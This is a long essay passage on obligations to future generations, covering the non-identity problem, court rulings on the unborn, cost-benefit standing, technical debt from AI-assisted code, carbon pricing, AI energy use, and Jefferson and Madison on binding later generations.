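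A person comes from one egg and one sperm, and a slightly later conception would very probably have produced someone else. So any policy that changes where people work, whom they meet or when they go to bed will gradually change who is born. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus student exchange programme, which began in 1987, may have led to more than a million babies. Few of them would have existed if their parents had stayed at home. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

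Parfit stipulates the second premise, which would be false of a policy that left people with lives not worth living. The third expresses the usual, comparative idea of harm. The fifth is often called the *person-affecting* view, which Parfit summarised as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

Parfit did not accept the conclusion that Depletion is not wrong. The "great lowering of the quality of life", he wrote, must provide some moral reason against it. David Boonin does accept the conclusion, and suggests that people condemn Depletion because low welfare usually indicates that somebody has been made worse off, and they forget that here it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that philosophers who have known the distinction since Parfit still find Depletion wrong. If the conclusion were accepted, a government could also escape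 criticism for almost any damage in the distant future, because its policy had affected enough lives to change who was born.

### Three replies and what they cost

The most direct reply is to reject the fifth premise and judge outcomes by how well people live in them, whoever those people are. On this view, depletion is worse because it leads to lives at 40 when there could have been lives at 80. Parfit supported this kind of view with a case about two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a rare condition and treat the fetus. The other would test women before conception and advise carriers to wait two months, after which the condition disappears. If the programmes prevent the same handicap equally often, Parfit thinks they are equally worthwhile, even though the first cures children who would have existed anyway and the second leads to the birth of different children.

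This impersonal reply leads to conclusions that are hard to accept when the number of people also varies. If the best outcome has the most total welfare, then a billion people at welfare level 1 are better than ten million at level 80, because the totals are 1,000 million and 800 million. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids it, but implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is slightly happier.

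Some philosophers instead set a critical level of welfare and hold that lives below it reduce the value of an outcome, even if they are worth living. Suppose the level is 10. Adding a hundred people with welfare of 5 then contributes 100 × (5 − 10) = −500, while adding one person in agony, with welfare of −100, contributes −100 − 10 = −110. The theory therefore implies that adding the person in agony is better, a result that Gustaf Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*.

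A city comparing two water systems can avoid most of these problems by comparing equal numbers of households. Even then, if Depletion is wrong only because it makes the world worse, nobody in the depleted world has a complaint of her own. The impersonal reply therefore counts future people in the total without entitling any of them to a justification.

Other philosophers keep the person-affecting view and change the idea of harm. On a threshold account, an act harms a person if it causes her to live below some decent minimum, even if she could not have existed otherwise. If the minimum is 50, Depletion harms everyone who lives at 40 because they are worse off than they ought to be, even though no other choice would have made them better off. This gives future people a claim, and a city could easily turn the minimum into a rule that blocks an option.

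But someone has to decide where the minimum lies, and the account doesn't protect people above it. If Depletion left remote people at 55 where Conservation would have led to 80, they would have no complaint. The account also gives odd results for living people. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible plainly harms him without pushing him below any plausible minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a revised account on which an act can harm someone either by making her worse off or by leaving her below the minimum. This revision counts the theft as a harm, but it still gives the remote people at 55 no complaint.

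Parfit also doubted such claims because a person who is glad to be alive might waive her complaint about the act that led to her birth. Defenders answer that she can be glad to exist and still have a complaint about the conditions. A related difficulty arises if the threshold is a right, such as the right not to be born into slavery. A couple who sell their future child into slavery would violate this right, but so would an enslaved couple who have a child they cannot free, and few people would say that the enslaved couple act wrongly.

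Contractualists, whose test of reasonable rejection appeared among the substitutes for consent, can reply without appealing to harm. Rahul Kumar argues that principles settle what people owe one another under general descriptions, so people can work out what an employer owes an employee without knowing either of them. If the employer breaks the principle, the particular employee can say that he wronged her. Similarly, someone living under depleted conditions fits the description "future person", and she has been wronged if a future person could reasonably reject the principle that permitted Depletion.

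People can be wronged without ending up worse off, which helps Kumar's argument. In an example from the philosopher James Woodward, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Paul Hurley and Rivka Weinberg make a similar, more general point in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* They trace the problem to theories on which every reason is a reason to bring about the best state of affairs, and argue that theories centred on what people owe each other can explain how the victims are wronged.

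It is hard to say whose objection this is. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, finds two readings of Kumar's proposal and rejects both. On the first, the type "future person" has the reason to object. But only people have reasons, and the actual person in the depleted world seems to lack this one, since she would not exist under any principle that ruled out Depletion. On the second, she objects because Depletion is bad for people of her type. That objection is not about her own life, and Scanlon's theory allows only personal objections. Martin concludes that a follower of Scanlon cannot use types to solve the problem.

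This seems to be a serious objection to Kumar's proposal as part of Scanlon's theory, but it is less damaging to the practice he describes. He points out that claims about risk are always general. A driver's chance of dying on a certain road is a fact about drivers on that road, and we can say that a missing barrier puts her at risk without knowing who she is. Forecasts are general too, since they predict what will happen to households of a certain kind. An AI system that reports a burden on "a household connected to the old mains in 2056" has already described a type of household. However, this means the official can no longer say, without further argument, that the patch is worse for the particular people who will live there.

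### How the problem grows with time

The three replies matter only for people whose existence depends on the decision. A rough calculation shows how many there could be. If the city's population is stable, everyone lives to exactly 80, and ages are evenly spread, then *t* years after the decision, the share of residents who were already alive when the city made it is 1 − *t*/80, which reaches zero at year 80. The share is higher among adults, because the people born since the decision are the youngest.

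| Years after the decision | Share of residents already alive at the decision | Share of adults already alive at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 100% |
| 30 | 63% | 81% |
| 60 | 25% | 32% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who maintains the control software in 2031 is at least a teenager in 2026, so the city's choice cannot affect whether she exists. If the patch gives her a worse job than the rebuild would have, she can compare the two and complain in the ordinary way. Neither the non-identity problem nor the objection from non-existence undermines her complaint.

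About four in five adult residents in 2056 were already alive in 2026, including the five-year-old. Whether they grew up in the city or moved there later does not affect the figures. If each household pays $2,500 more under the patch, an average of roughly $2,000 of that falls on people who would have existed under either option. Those people are enough to support a complaint against the patch. David Heyd, who accepts the conclusion of the non-identity argument, makes the same point with the example of a man who buries broken glass in a wood before he conceives a child. Even if the man cannot harm his own child this way, he may harm his neighbour's, and that makes the act wrong.

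The remaining adults, those under 30, are harder to classify. Some would have been born anyway, but others exist only because of what the city chose. Strictly, someone who defends the comparative idea of harm should not count this second group among the people the patch harms. Leaving them out would not help the city, because the same pipes and bills serve everyone. Harm to 81% of the adults would give the city a reason to avoid the extra cost, and acting on that reason would also lower the bill for the rest, whoever they turned out to be.

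By 2226 everyone alive at the time of the decision will be dead, and almost everyone living then may exist only because of it. Suppose the cheap option lets a poison into the aquifer under the city that will reach the wells in two hundred years. No resident of 2226 can say that the rebuild would have been better for her, so the official has to choose among the replies. The official can count the illness as a loss for whoever is living there, or say that people without safe water are below any decent minimum.

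The threshold seems more useful this far ahead. Counting the loss would require a forecast of how many people will live there in 2226 and how well, which nobody can give, while the minimum can be applied knowing only that people will still need to drink. The lack of protection above the minimum also matters less when the harm to future residents is poisoned water than it would if they had fewer parks.

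The non-identity problem has very little force when the damage occurs within a few years, and not much when it occurs within thirty. It is strongest when the damage lasts for centuries. Buried nuclear waste is therefore a good example for a philosopher who wants to show that nobody is harmed, while code that somebody will have to replace by 2050 is a poor one.

### What courts have granted

Courts have had to decide whether people not yet born can have a claim, even though philosophers disagree. In 1990 a group of Filipino children, with their parents and an environmental organisation, sued the secretary for natural resources to have all the country's timber licences cancelled. According to their complaint, the country had about 850,000 hectares of old-growth rainforest and 3 million hectares of secondary forest left, while the licences covered 3.89 million hectares, slightly more than the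 two combined. The children said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

Writing for the Philippine Supreme Court in *Oposa vs. Factoran*, Justice Hilario Davide (1993) found "no difficulty" in ruling that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations. He based this on each generation's responsibility to the next to preserve the environment, and on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. He reasoned that the children, by asserting their own right, were also performing their duty to protect it for later generations.

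The outcome of this famous ruling depended very little on the part about the unborn. The defendants had not contested the class suit. The children were alive, their parents had joined them, and the right that Davide relied on belonged to them as citizens, so the case could have gone ahead even if nobody had mentioned later generations. The Supreme Court also did not cancel any licences. It set aside the lower court's dismissal and required the plaintiffs to bring in the licence holders, but the plaintiffs then did not pursue the case. The government later restricted logging in the remaining old-growth forest, but the legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan nevertheless called the case a Pyrrhic victory.

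The phrase has since become a legal category. An opinion of September 2014, excerpted by the legal database Lawyerly, describes "minors and generations yet unborn" as a category of real party in interest, meaning someone who stands to gain or lose by the judgment. Justice Marvic Leonen pointed out a danger in this when he concurred in *Arigo v. Swift*, a case from the same year about a damaged reef. A judgment binds the parties to it, so if living children sue for the unborn and lose, the unborn may be unable to bring the case again when they grow up, and may be worse off than if they had been given no claim at all.

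On 24 March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that part of the country's 2019 climate law was unconstitutional because it did not say in enough detail how emissions would fall after 2030. The complainants, many of them young, argued that the law let Germany use up most of what it could still emit too soon, so that they would face drastic restrictions on their freedom later. The judges agreed that this already affected the complainants' fundamental rights. They also stated that people not yet born have no such rights at present, although the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind.

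The successful claim against the law therefore belonged to living people who would still be alive in the 2030s and 2040s. Parliament responded within months with stricter targets, which will also benefit people not yet born. The non-identity problem did not apply because the complainants existed before the law did. No living person could have made the same claim if all the damage had been due in 2226.

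The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. The United Nations General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences for, among others, people "of the present and future generations" whom climate change affects. The judges treated fairness between generations as a principle that guides how states should interpret their existing duties, and held that states should have due regard for the interests of future generations when they make climate policy. The opinion is not binding, and it gives the unborn no way to bring a case. "Due regard" requires more than a mention, but it does not settle how much future interests count when they conflict with present ones.

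### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

Economists face the question of standing whenever they add up costs and benefits. In *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986), Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae borrowed the word from law to mean the right to have one's gains and losses included in the sum. Their hard cases included foreigners, criminals and future generations. For example, an analyst who assesses a programme against burglary must decide whether to count the burglars' lost income as a cost. The calculation can't settle this, because the analyst has to know whose losses count before starting it.

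Such an analysis can account for later people in two ways, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the city has 100,000 households now and will have 100,000 in 2056. If later households count in their own right, the extra $2,500 that each pays under the patch comes to $250 million before discounting. The analyst could instead ask present households what they would pay to spare later ones that cost. If the average answer is $20, the same burden is valued at $2 million. The households of 2056 have no standing under this second method, because it counts only the concern that present households feel for them and would value the burden at zero without that concern.

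Full inclusion also has limits. Under a standard test in cost-benefit analysis, a choice passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. With the figures above, and still without discounting, the patch passes because present households save $3,000 each and could pay later ones $2,500, leaving $500. The test doesn't require anyone to make the payment, so a household of 2056 may have full standing in the analysis and still bear the $2,500 loss without compensation.

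An AI analysis that adds up the effects on "current customers" over ten years gives no standing to anyone who arrives in year eleven. The official can ask for the population counted and the final year to be shown at the top of the output, next to the recommendation, so that a reader who disagrees can change them and rerun the analysis.

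## Technical debt and environmental damage as costs passed on

A city that agrees to count the households of 2056 still has to estimate how its decision will harm them. The patch leaves them technical debt in the control software. If the old pumps use more electricity than new ones would, and that electricity comes from a gas plant, the patch also adds carbon dioxide to the air. Later residents can often pay to repair the software, but some of the damage from the emissions will be permanent.

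### How a shortcut becomes somebody else's work

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program for managing investments. He thought a little debt was useful if programmers soon repaid it with a rewrite. Otherwise, he wrote, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". The principal is the work the programmers skipped, and the interest is the extra effort that later changes take until someone does that work.

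The interest on technical debt is the extra work that poor code causes, and it falls due only when somebody has to change or run the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a definition that calls technical debt an "actual or contingent liability". A clumsy module that nobody touches again may never cause any extra work. The debt metaphor is misleading in one respect, because a bank expects the borrower to repay, whereas a programmer can save time with a shortcut and leave the extra work to whoever has the job next.

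Suppose a programmer connects new sensors to the old waterworks program with a shortcut that saves 10 days but then takes a maintainer one day a month to deal with. After *m* months, the net loss is *m* − 10 days of work.

| Months since the shortcut | Days saved at the start | Days of interest so far | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 days saved |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | break-even |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 days lost |
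| 60 | 10 | 60 | 50 days lost |

If the programmer leaves after six months, she is four days ahead and her successors lose the other 54 days to interest. Suppose a proper repair takes 15 days, because whoever does it must first work out what the code does. A maintainer who arrives at month 12 could make the repair and prevent 48 days of interest. But if she expects to stay for only a year, the repair takes 15 days of her time and saves her 12. Four such maintainers in a row could each sensibly leave the shortcut alone and together lose 48 days, although the first could have removed it in 15.

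The shortcut may still be the right choice. It saves two days overall if the city retires the program after eight months, and finishing ten days early could matter a great deal if a pump is about to fail.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the metaphor to systems that learn from data. They pointed out that the learning code is a small part of such a system, and that much of the maintenance work is on the data and the surrounding code. A model combines its inputs, so changing one can alter how it uses all the others. Other teams may also start relying on its output without telling anyone. If the billing office began using the waterworks' pump-failure score, an engineer who improved the score in 2040 could disrupt the bills without knowing the two were connected.

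To compare the patch with the rebuild, an AI system would need to estimate how long the program will stay in use, how often people will change it, how much longer each change will take, and what a repair would cost. The city's records of how long its previous programs lasted and how often staff altered them can help with the first two. Without such estimates, the system can report only the ten days saved.

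### What happens to code that AI tools help to write

AI coding tools can produce a working change quickly, but someone still has to understand it later. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, and accounts for general trends using colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

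Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. After removing company-wide trends, the main estimate for AI use is 1.46 times. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were hard to distinguish from zero. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% figure is statistically uncertain. A waterworks running software from the 1990s may therefore not see the larger gain.

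The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reverts are a poor measure of technical debt, because people revert code that fails, and code with technical debt usually works. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

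Code review also teaches a second person how the code works, so less review may leave fewer people able to maintain it. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, 67.5% of the pull requests that people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of all the pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review.

Measurements of the code itself give more reason for concern. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster for two months, but then the gain disappeared. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Both increases persisted. Much of the increase happened because the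 projects had more code. After accounting for project size and pace, the study found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents, which can write whole changes on their own. The agents increased warnings and complexity across projects but brought meaningful speed gains only in projects new to AI. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports a small increase of 2.4% in rework, at a constant number of pull requests, after GitHub Copilot became available.

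A problem fixed the next day does much less harm than one that stays for years. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that automatic tools found in about 302,600 AI-attributed changes across 6,299 repositories. Of these problems, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. The AI-attributed changes removed slightly more "code smells", or signs of code that is hard to maintain, than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The study has no comparison group of human-written changes, so it cannot show whether debt from AI tools lasts longer than the debt people leave without them.

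Borg and colleagues compared the maintainability of code written with and without AI assistance in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application with AI assistance and others without it, and different developers then extended the code without AI. Those who extended the AI-assisted code were not significantly slower, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that AI assistance does not always make code harder to maintain, but the experiment used one application and the tools of late 2024, before agents that write whole changes became common.

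*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own work, and the gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task.

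This suggests that an AI system maintaining the waterworks program needs tests for everything earlier changes were meant to do, and should not treat a job as finished while any test fails. Passing those tests would not show whether a person could understand the code, since the later maintainers in this experiment were all agents. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that humans still make most of the later changes to code from agents.

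Researchers also disagree about how long AI-written code lasts. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that lines from agents survive at least as often as human lines, although bug fixes make up a somewhat larger share of the changes to them. Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways and found that the result can depend on the method. For the autonomous agent Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories suggested that its code was modified sooner than human code, but only 3 did once the analysis allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, since a line may last because it is good or because people are afraid to change it.

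Rahman and colleagues compare published studies that followed code for between three days and about a year. A six-month study of the sensor shortcut would have recorded a saving of four days. Nobody can yet measure how much code from today's agents will cost to maintain for five years or eventually replace, or what will happen when the last person who understood the system leaves.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

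The *social cost of carbon*, a standard measure in economics, is the value today of all the damage that one additional tonne of carbon dioxide will cause across the world over the coming centuries.

The calculation starts with a forecast of population, income and emissions. Analysts run a climate model on this forecast, then run it again with some extra carbon dioxide in a single year. The second run is very slightly warmer for a long time, because a substantial part of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Other models translate the difference in temperature and sea level into deaths, crop losses, flooded property and energy bills, and put a money value on each. Finally, the analysts discount each year's additional damage to the present and add the results:

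SCC = Σ (*D′ₜ* − *Dₜ*) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *D′ₜ* is the damage in year *t* with the extra tonne, *Dₜ* is the damage without it, and *r* is the discount rate. If the tonne causes $4 of extra damage thirty years from now and the rate is 2%, that year contributes 4 / 1.02³⁰, or about $2.21.

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, using a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, so it depends heavily on the rate, which is itself disputed. The first Trump administration had used values of about $1 to $7, largely because it applied higher rates and counted only damage inside the United States. Counting only domestic damage was partly a decision about whose harm matters, since it left out everyone in other countries who will suffer the same warming.

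The United States has since largely stopped using the figure. In January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing American Energy* disbanded the working group behind the federal estimates and withdrew its guidance. The order called the calculation logically deficient, poorly grounded in science and politicised. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless the law plainly required it. Leaving the damage out counts it as zero, and the uncertainty in a range of $120 to $340 is no reason to prefer that value.

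Since 2009 the United Kingdom has based its carbon values on the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet its climate targets, rather than on the damage each tonne causes. The values published in 2021 are £260 for a tonne emitted in 2025 and £378 for one emitted in 2050, in 2020 prices, with low and high values about 50% either side. The British figure is higher than the American one was, but this does not mean that British officials expect more damage, because it reflects roughly what a department would have to pay to make up for its emissions elsewhere. This method relies on the target to protect future people, and the carbon value does not show whether the target is too weak.

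The models behind a single damage figure cover only some of the harm, and have trouble with ocean acidification, lost species and abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Adding up money losses also hides who bears them. A dollar lost by a farmer in Bangladesh in 2080 normally counts the same, before discounting, as a dollar lost that year by a homeowner in Florida, although the loss may hurt the farmer far more. An official who sees only "$190 a tonne" cannot tell whether the damage harms many people slightly or a few people severely.

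### The electricity, water and hardware behind AI

AI systems create some of these burdens. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity use. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient the hardware becomes and how soon utilities can connect new sites. These figures include uses unrelated to AI, such as storing photographs and streaming films, and AI's share is also an estimate.

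A single assumption can change a forecast of AI demand enormously. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) imagine 1.47 billion phones each sending 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or about 88 billion requests a second worldwide. If each phone sent one request a minute instead, the total would be 3,600 times smaller.

A data centre's emissions depend on how much electricity it uses and where that electricity comes from. A site that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, this causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions, or $67 million of damage at $190 a tonne. On a grid that emits 0.05 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the damage is about $8 million. The International Energy Agency estimated that the electricity used by all data centres causes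 about 180 million tonnes of emissions a year, rising to about 300 million by 2035 in its central scenario.

Water use is a more local problem. The agency estimated that data centres consume around 560 billion litres a year, including the water needed to generate their electricity and make their chips, and that this could reach about 1,200 billion by 2030. But the global total is a poor measure of harm, because water taken from a shrinking aquifer leaves later people with less to drink, while water that evaporates in a rainy region may not affect them at all. An AI system would need data on the source of the water, how quickly it refills and who else depends on it.

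Chips and servers also become waste, often after only a few years, and the people who live near the dumps may never have used the AI systems that ran on them. In *E-waste Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030.

The pumps have a far larger footprint than the official's question to the AI system. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes training. A pump that draws 100 kilowatts all year uses 876,000 kilowatt-hours, so a replacement that uses 10% less electricity saves as much in a year as 365 million such prompts use. A useful assistant would include the pumps' electricity use in its comparison, along with the local grid's emissions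 over the pumps' expected life.

### Costs that later people can repair, and costs they cannot

A deferred cost is less serious if the people who inherit it can end it at a reasonable price. A maintainer who finds the problem caused by the sensor shortcut can remove it with 15 days' work, which spares her successors decades of extra work. The city could also set aside the money for those 15 days when it takes the shortcut. It would then save 10 days of work and pay for 15, so the shortcut would make sense only if finishing early was worth at least five days' work to the city. Requiring the people who benefit to fund the repair is a fairly good test of whether they needed the shortcut or only preferred somebody else to pay.

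Much environmental damage cannot be repaired this way. Carbon dioxide is a partial exception, since later people could in principle remove it from the air, at considerable expense. But removing it would not bring back an extinct species, or restore a melted ice sheet soon enough to help people living on the coast. Pumping too much water from some clay-rich aquifers permanently compacts the ground, which reduces how much water they can hold even if the rain returns.

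Damage from software is not always easier to reverse than damage to the environment. A river warmed by a data centre will cool again when the data centre closes, and recyclers can recover metals from old chips. But bad software can do permanent harm. If a security flaw exposes a city's medical records, fixing the flaw will not make those records private again. Software can also become harder to repair over time, as the few people who understand an old program retire.

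Adding up expected damage can hide the difference between damage that later people can repair and damage they can't. Suppose two options each have a one-in-two chance of causing damage worth 200, so each has an expected cost of 100. If later people can repair only the first option's damage, for 30 and before it does any harm, that option's expected cost falls to 15 while the other's stays at 100. An AI system that ignores repair will rank the two equally. To tell them apart, it needs to record for each cost whether anyone can reverse it, at what price and by what date, and whether the people who inherit it will have the money and knowledge to do so.

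Uncertainty then gives the official a reason to wait before taking an irreversible step, if waiting does little harm. Supporters of the Welsh call to pause data-centre approvals could use the same reasoning, because a government can approve a building later but cannot undo its emissions. But waiting also does harm, and a city with failing pumps cannot wait long.

### Whether inherited benefits cancel the costs

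Later people also inherit benefits that the shortcuts and emissions helped to produce. The households of 2056 will have had running water for thirty years, partly because of a program full of technical debt. They may also have medicines that somebody discovered using AI powered by electricity from gas. It can seem ungrateful of them to complain about the harms. Shiffrin's case of the gold bars already gave one reason to doubt that a benefit can cancel a harm nobody agreed to. But even someone who weighs benefits and harms on a single scale has to check which benefits belong in the comparison.

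The benefit of the city's shortcut is whatever the city did with the ten days it saved, not the running water, which the rebuild would also have supplied. If its engineers spent those days fixing a leak that would have damaged the mains, later residents got some benefit in return for their 60 days of interest. Similarly, a new medicine is a reason to run the data centre, but it supports using gas only if cleaner electricity would have prevented or delayed the discovery. Sometimes it would have, and a delay of several years can be a serious loss to people who are ill.

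The objection has better support when AI itself reduces emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications, for instance in running factories and buildings, could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. It also warned that nothing currently ensures this adoption, and that cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. The cuts would also come from particular uses, so a company that runs its models to write advertisements cannot claim the emissions cuts from another company's factory.

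Benefits and harms may also reach different people. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) recommends documenting who bears the burdens of large AI systems for this reason, but notes that nobody can judge the harm without specific estimates. Crowcroft and colleagues expect companies to increasingly ration AI through prices and subscriptions as energy and network capacity run short. They propose a civil right to AI access that would protect both present users and future generations, within limits on energy use. Prices could fall instead, but if the forecast is right, many later people would be exposed to the warming even if they never paid for AI's benefits.

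Economists disagree about whether wealth can replace what later people lose, even if the same people receive both the wealth and the loss. Robert Solow argued in *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective* (1991) that the living owe later people a general capacity to live well, not any particular object or resource. On this view, a city may use up an aquifer if it leaves enough money and equipment to get water another way. Herman Daly replied to such views that produced goods often need natural ones to be useful, as a fishing boat needs fish. Solow's view works well for the waterworks program, which a richer city can replace. It is harder to apply to the aquifer, because the official would have to show that another water source will exist in 2056 and that the households that depended on the aquifer will be able to afford it.

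## Institutional precedent and model collapse as costs passed on

The household of 2056 can see what it pays for the old control software, but some decisions cause losses that never appear on a bill because they remove a choice or knowledge that later people would otherwise have had. A court ruling can bind people born decades later, and an AI model trained mostly on the output of earlier models may never mention the rare things those models left out.

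These losses are hard to price. Economists usually value a loss at what people would pay to avoid it, or at what a repair would cost. But people who have never heard of an option will not pay to get it back, and nobody can estimate the cost of repair without knowing what is missing. An AI system that adds up only priced costs will count these losses as zero.

### How a decision comes to bind later people

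In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court must follow the rulings of the courts above it on the same point of law. Suppose an appeal court rules in 2027 that a city takes reasonable care of its water mains if it follows an approved AI system's advice. If a household sues the city over a flooded cellar in 2056, the trial judge has to apply that ruling even if she thinks it was a mistake. The household can argue that its case is different, or try for years to get a higher court or the legislature to change the law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court accepted racially segregated railway carriages, and it did not reject segregation in public schools until 1954, in a case about children who had not been born when it decided *Plessy*.

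A decision can also bind people without legal force if it becomes more expensive to change. Suppose the city chooses a data format for its sensors in 2026. Moving to a better format would save $3 million whenever the city did it, but would cost $1 million plus $200,000 for each system that uses the old one. Two systems use the old format at the start, and two more join every year, so switching would cost $1.4 million in 2026, $3 million in 2030 and $13.4 million in 2056. The residents of 2056 are free to change the format, but they would be right to keep it because switching would cost more than it saves, even if the format was a poor choice in 2026.

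AI systems add another way to carry old decisions forward. Suppose a permit office rejected nearly every basement flat in one district because the sewer there flooded. The office then trains a system on data that include the district and outcome of each application, but not the state of the sewer. The system learns that applications from that district fail, and it keeps rejecting them after the city replaces the sewer in 2035. A judge who made the same decision would have written down the reason, so a later applicant could have pointed out that it no longer applied. If the office trains a replacement on this system's rejections, the new system will also reject these applications, years after the reason for doing so disappeared.

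### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He started from a principle he thought self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but do not own it outright. If a man could commit his land to paying his debts after his death, Jefferson argued, he could consume several generations' harvests in advance, and the land would then belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a whole society. Only the law of nature stands above two successive generations, so he compared them to independent nations, neither of which can tax the other.

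Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. From the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon, he worked out that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of the adults who made a law are gone, so the law expires, along with any debt or constitution they agreed to. Enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right". People now live longer, which extends the term. In the simplified population used earlier, where everyone lives to 80, half of the adults would be dead after about 30 years, so a thirty-year plan for the waterworks would roughly reach Jefferson's limit.

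Jefferson argued that the power of the living to repeal a law would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, he wrote, factions take over public councils, representation is unequal and bribery corrupts people, so a law with a time limit is much easier to manage than one that has to be repealed. This seems to be the most useful part of his argument for AI systems. The permit system keeps rejecting basement flats until someone with enough power notices and acts. If its authority ended on a fixed date, the people who wanted to keep it would have to explain why.

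In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison answered that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state. They also use what the dead built, and these improvements "form a charge against the living". Some debts benefit people not yet born as well as the living, such as one taken on to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. Others mainly benefit posterity, and Madison thought the United States' debt at the time might be one of them. He proposed as a test that later people should owe no more than earlier people gave them, and added that few national debts would pass it. A loan for a reservoir that serves the city for sixty years can pass this test, but a loan that only keeps water bills low in 2026 would fail.

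His practical objections are also strong. If all laws expired together, most property rights would expire too unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old arrangements or replace them. Anyone able to delay a vote could threaten society with anarchy. Madison also questioned Jefferson's reliance on majorities. A majority can bind a minority only if everyone has accepted majority rule, and people born later never expressly accepted it. He concluded that society has to infer tacit assent from the absence of dissent, which nobody can do for people not yet born.

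Madison has the better argument about property and constitutions, since people rely on them to plan their lives, but Jefferson has the better one about the permit system, because its authority could lapse in 2045 without anyone losing a home. They were closer than the exchange might suggest, since Madison wanted Congress to keep Jefferson's principle in view to curb unjust burdens on successors. But Madison's test needs an amount for both the benefit and the burden. A city can roughly compare the value of a reservoir with the loan that paid for it, but it has no similar figure for a court ruling that discourages lawsuits or for an option that people have forgotten.

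### Scores that produce their own evidence

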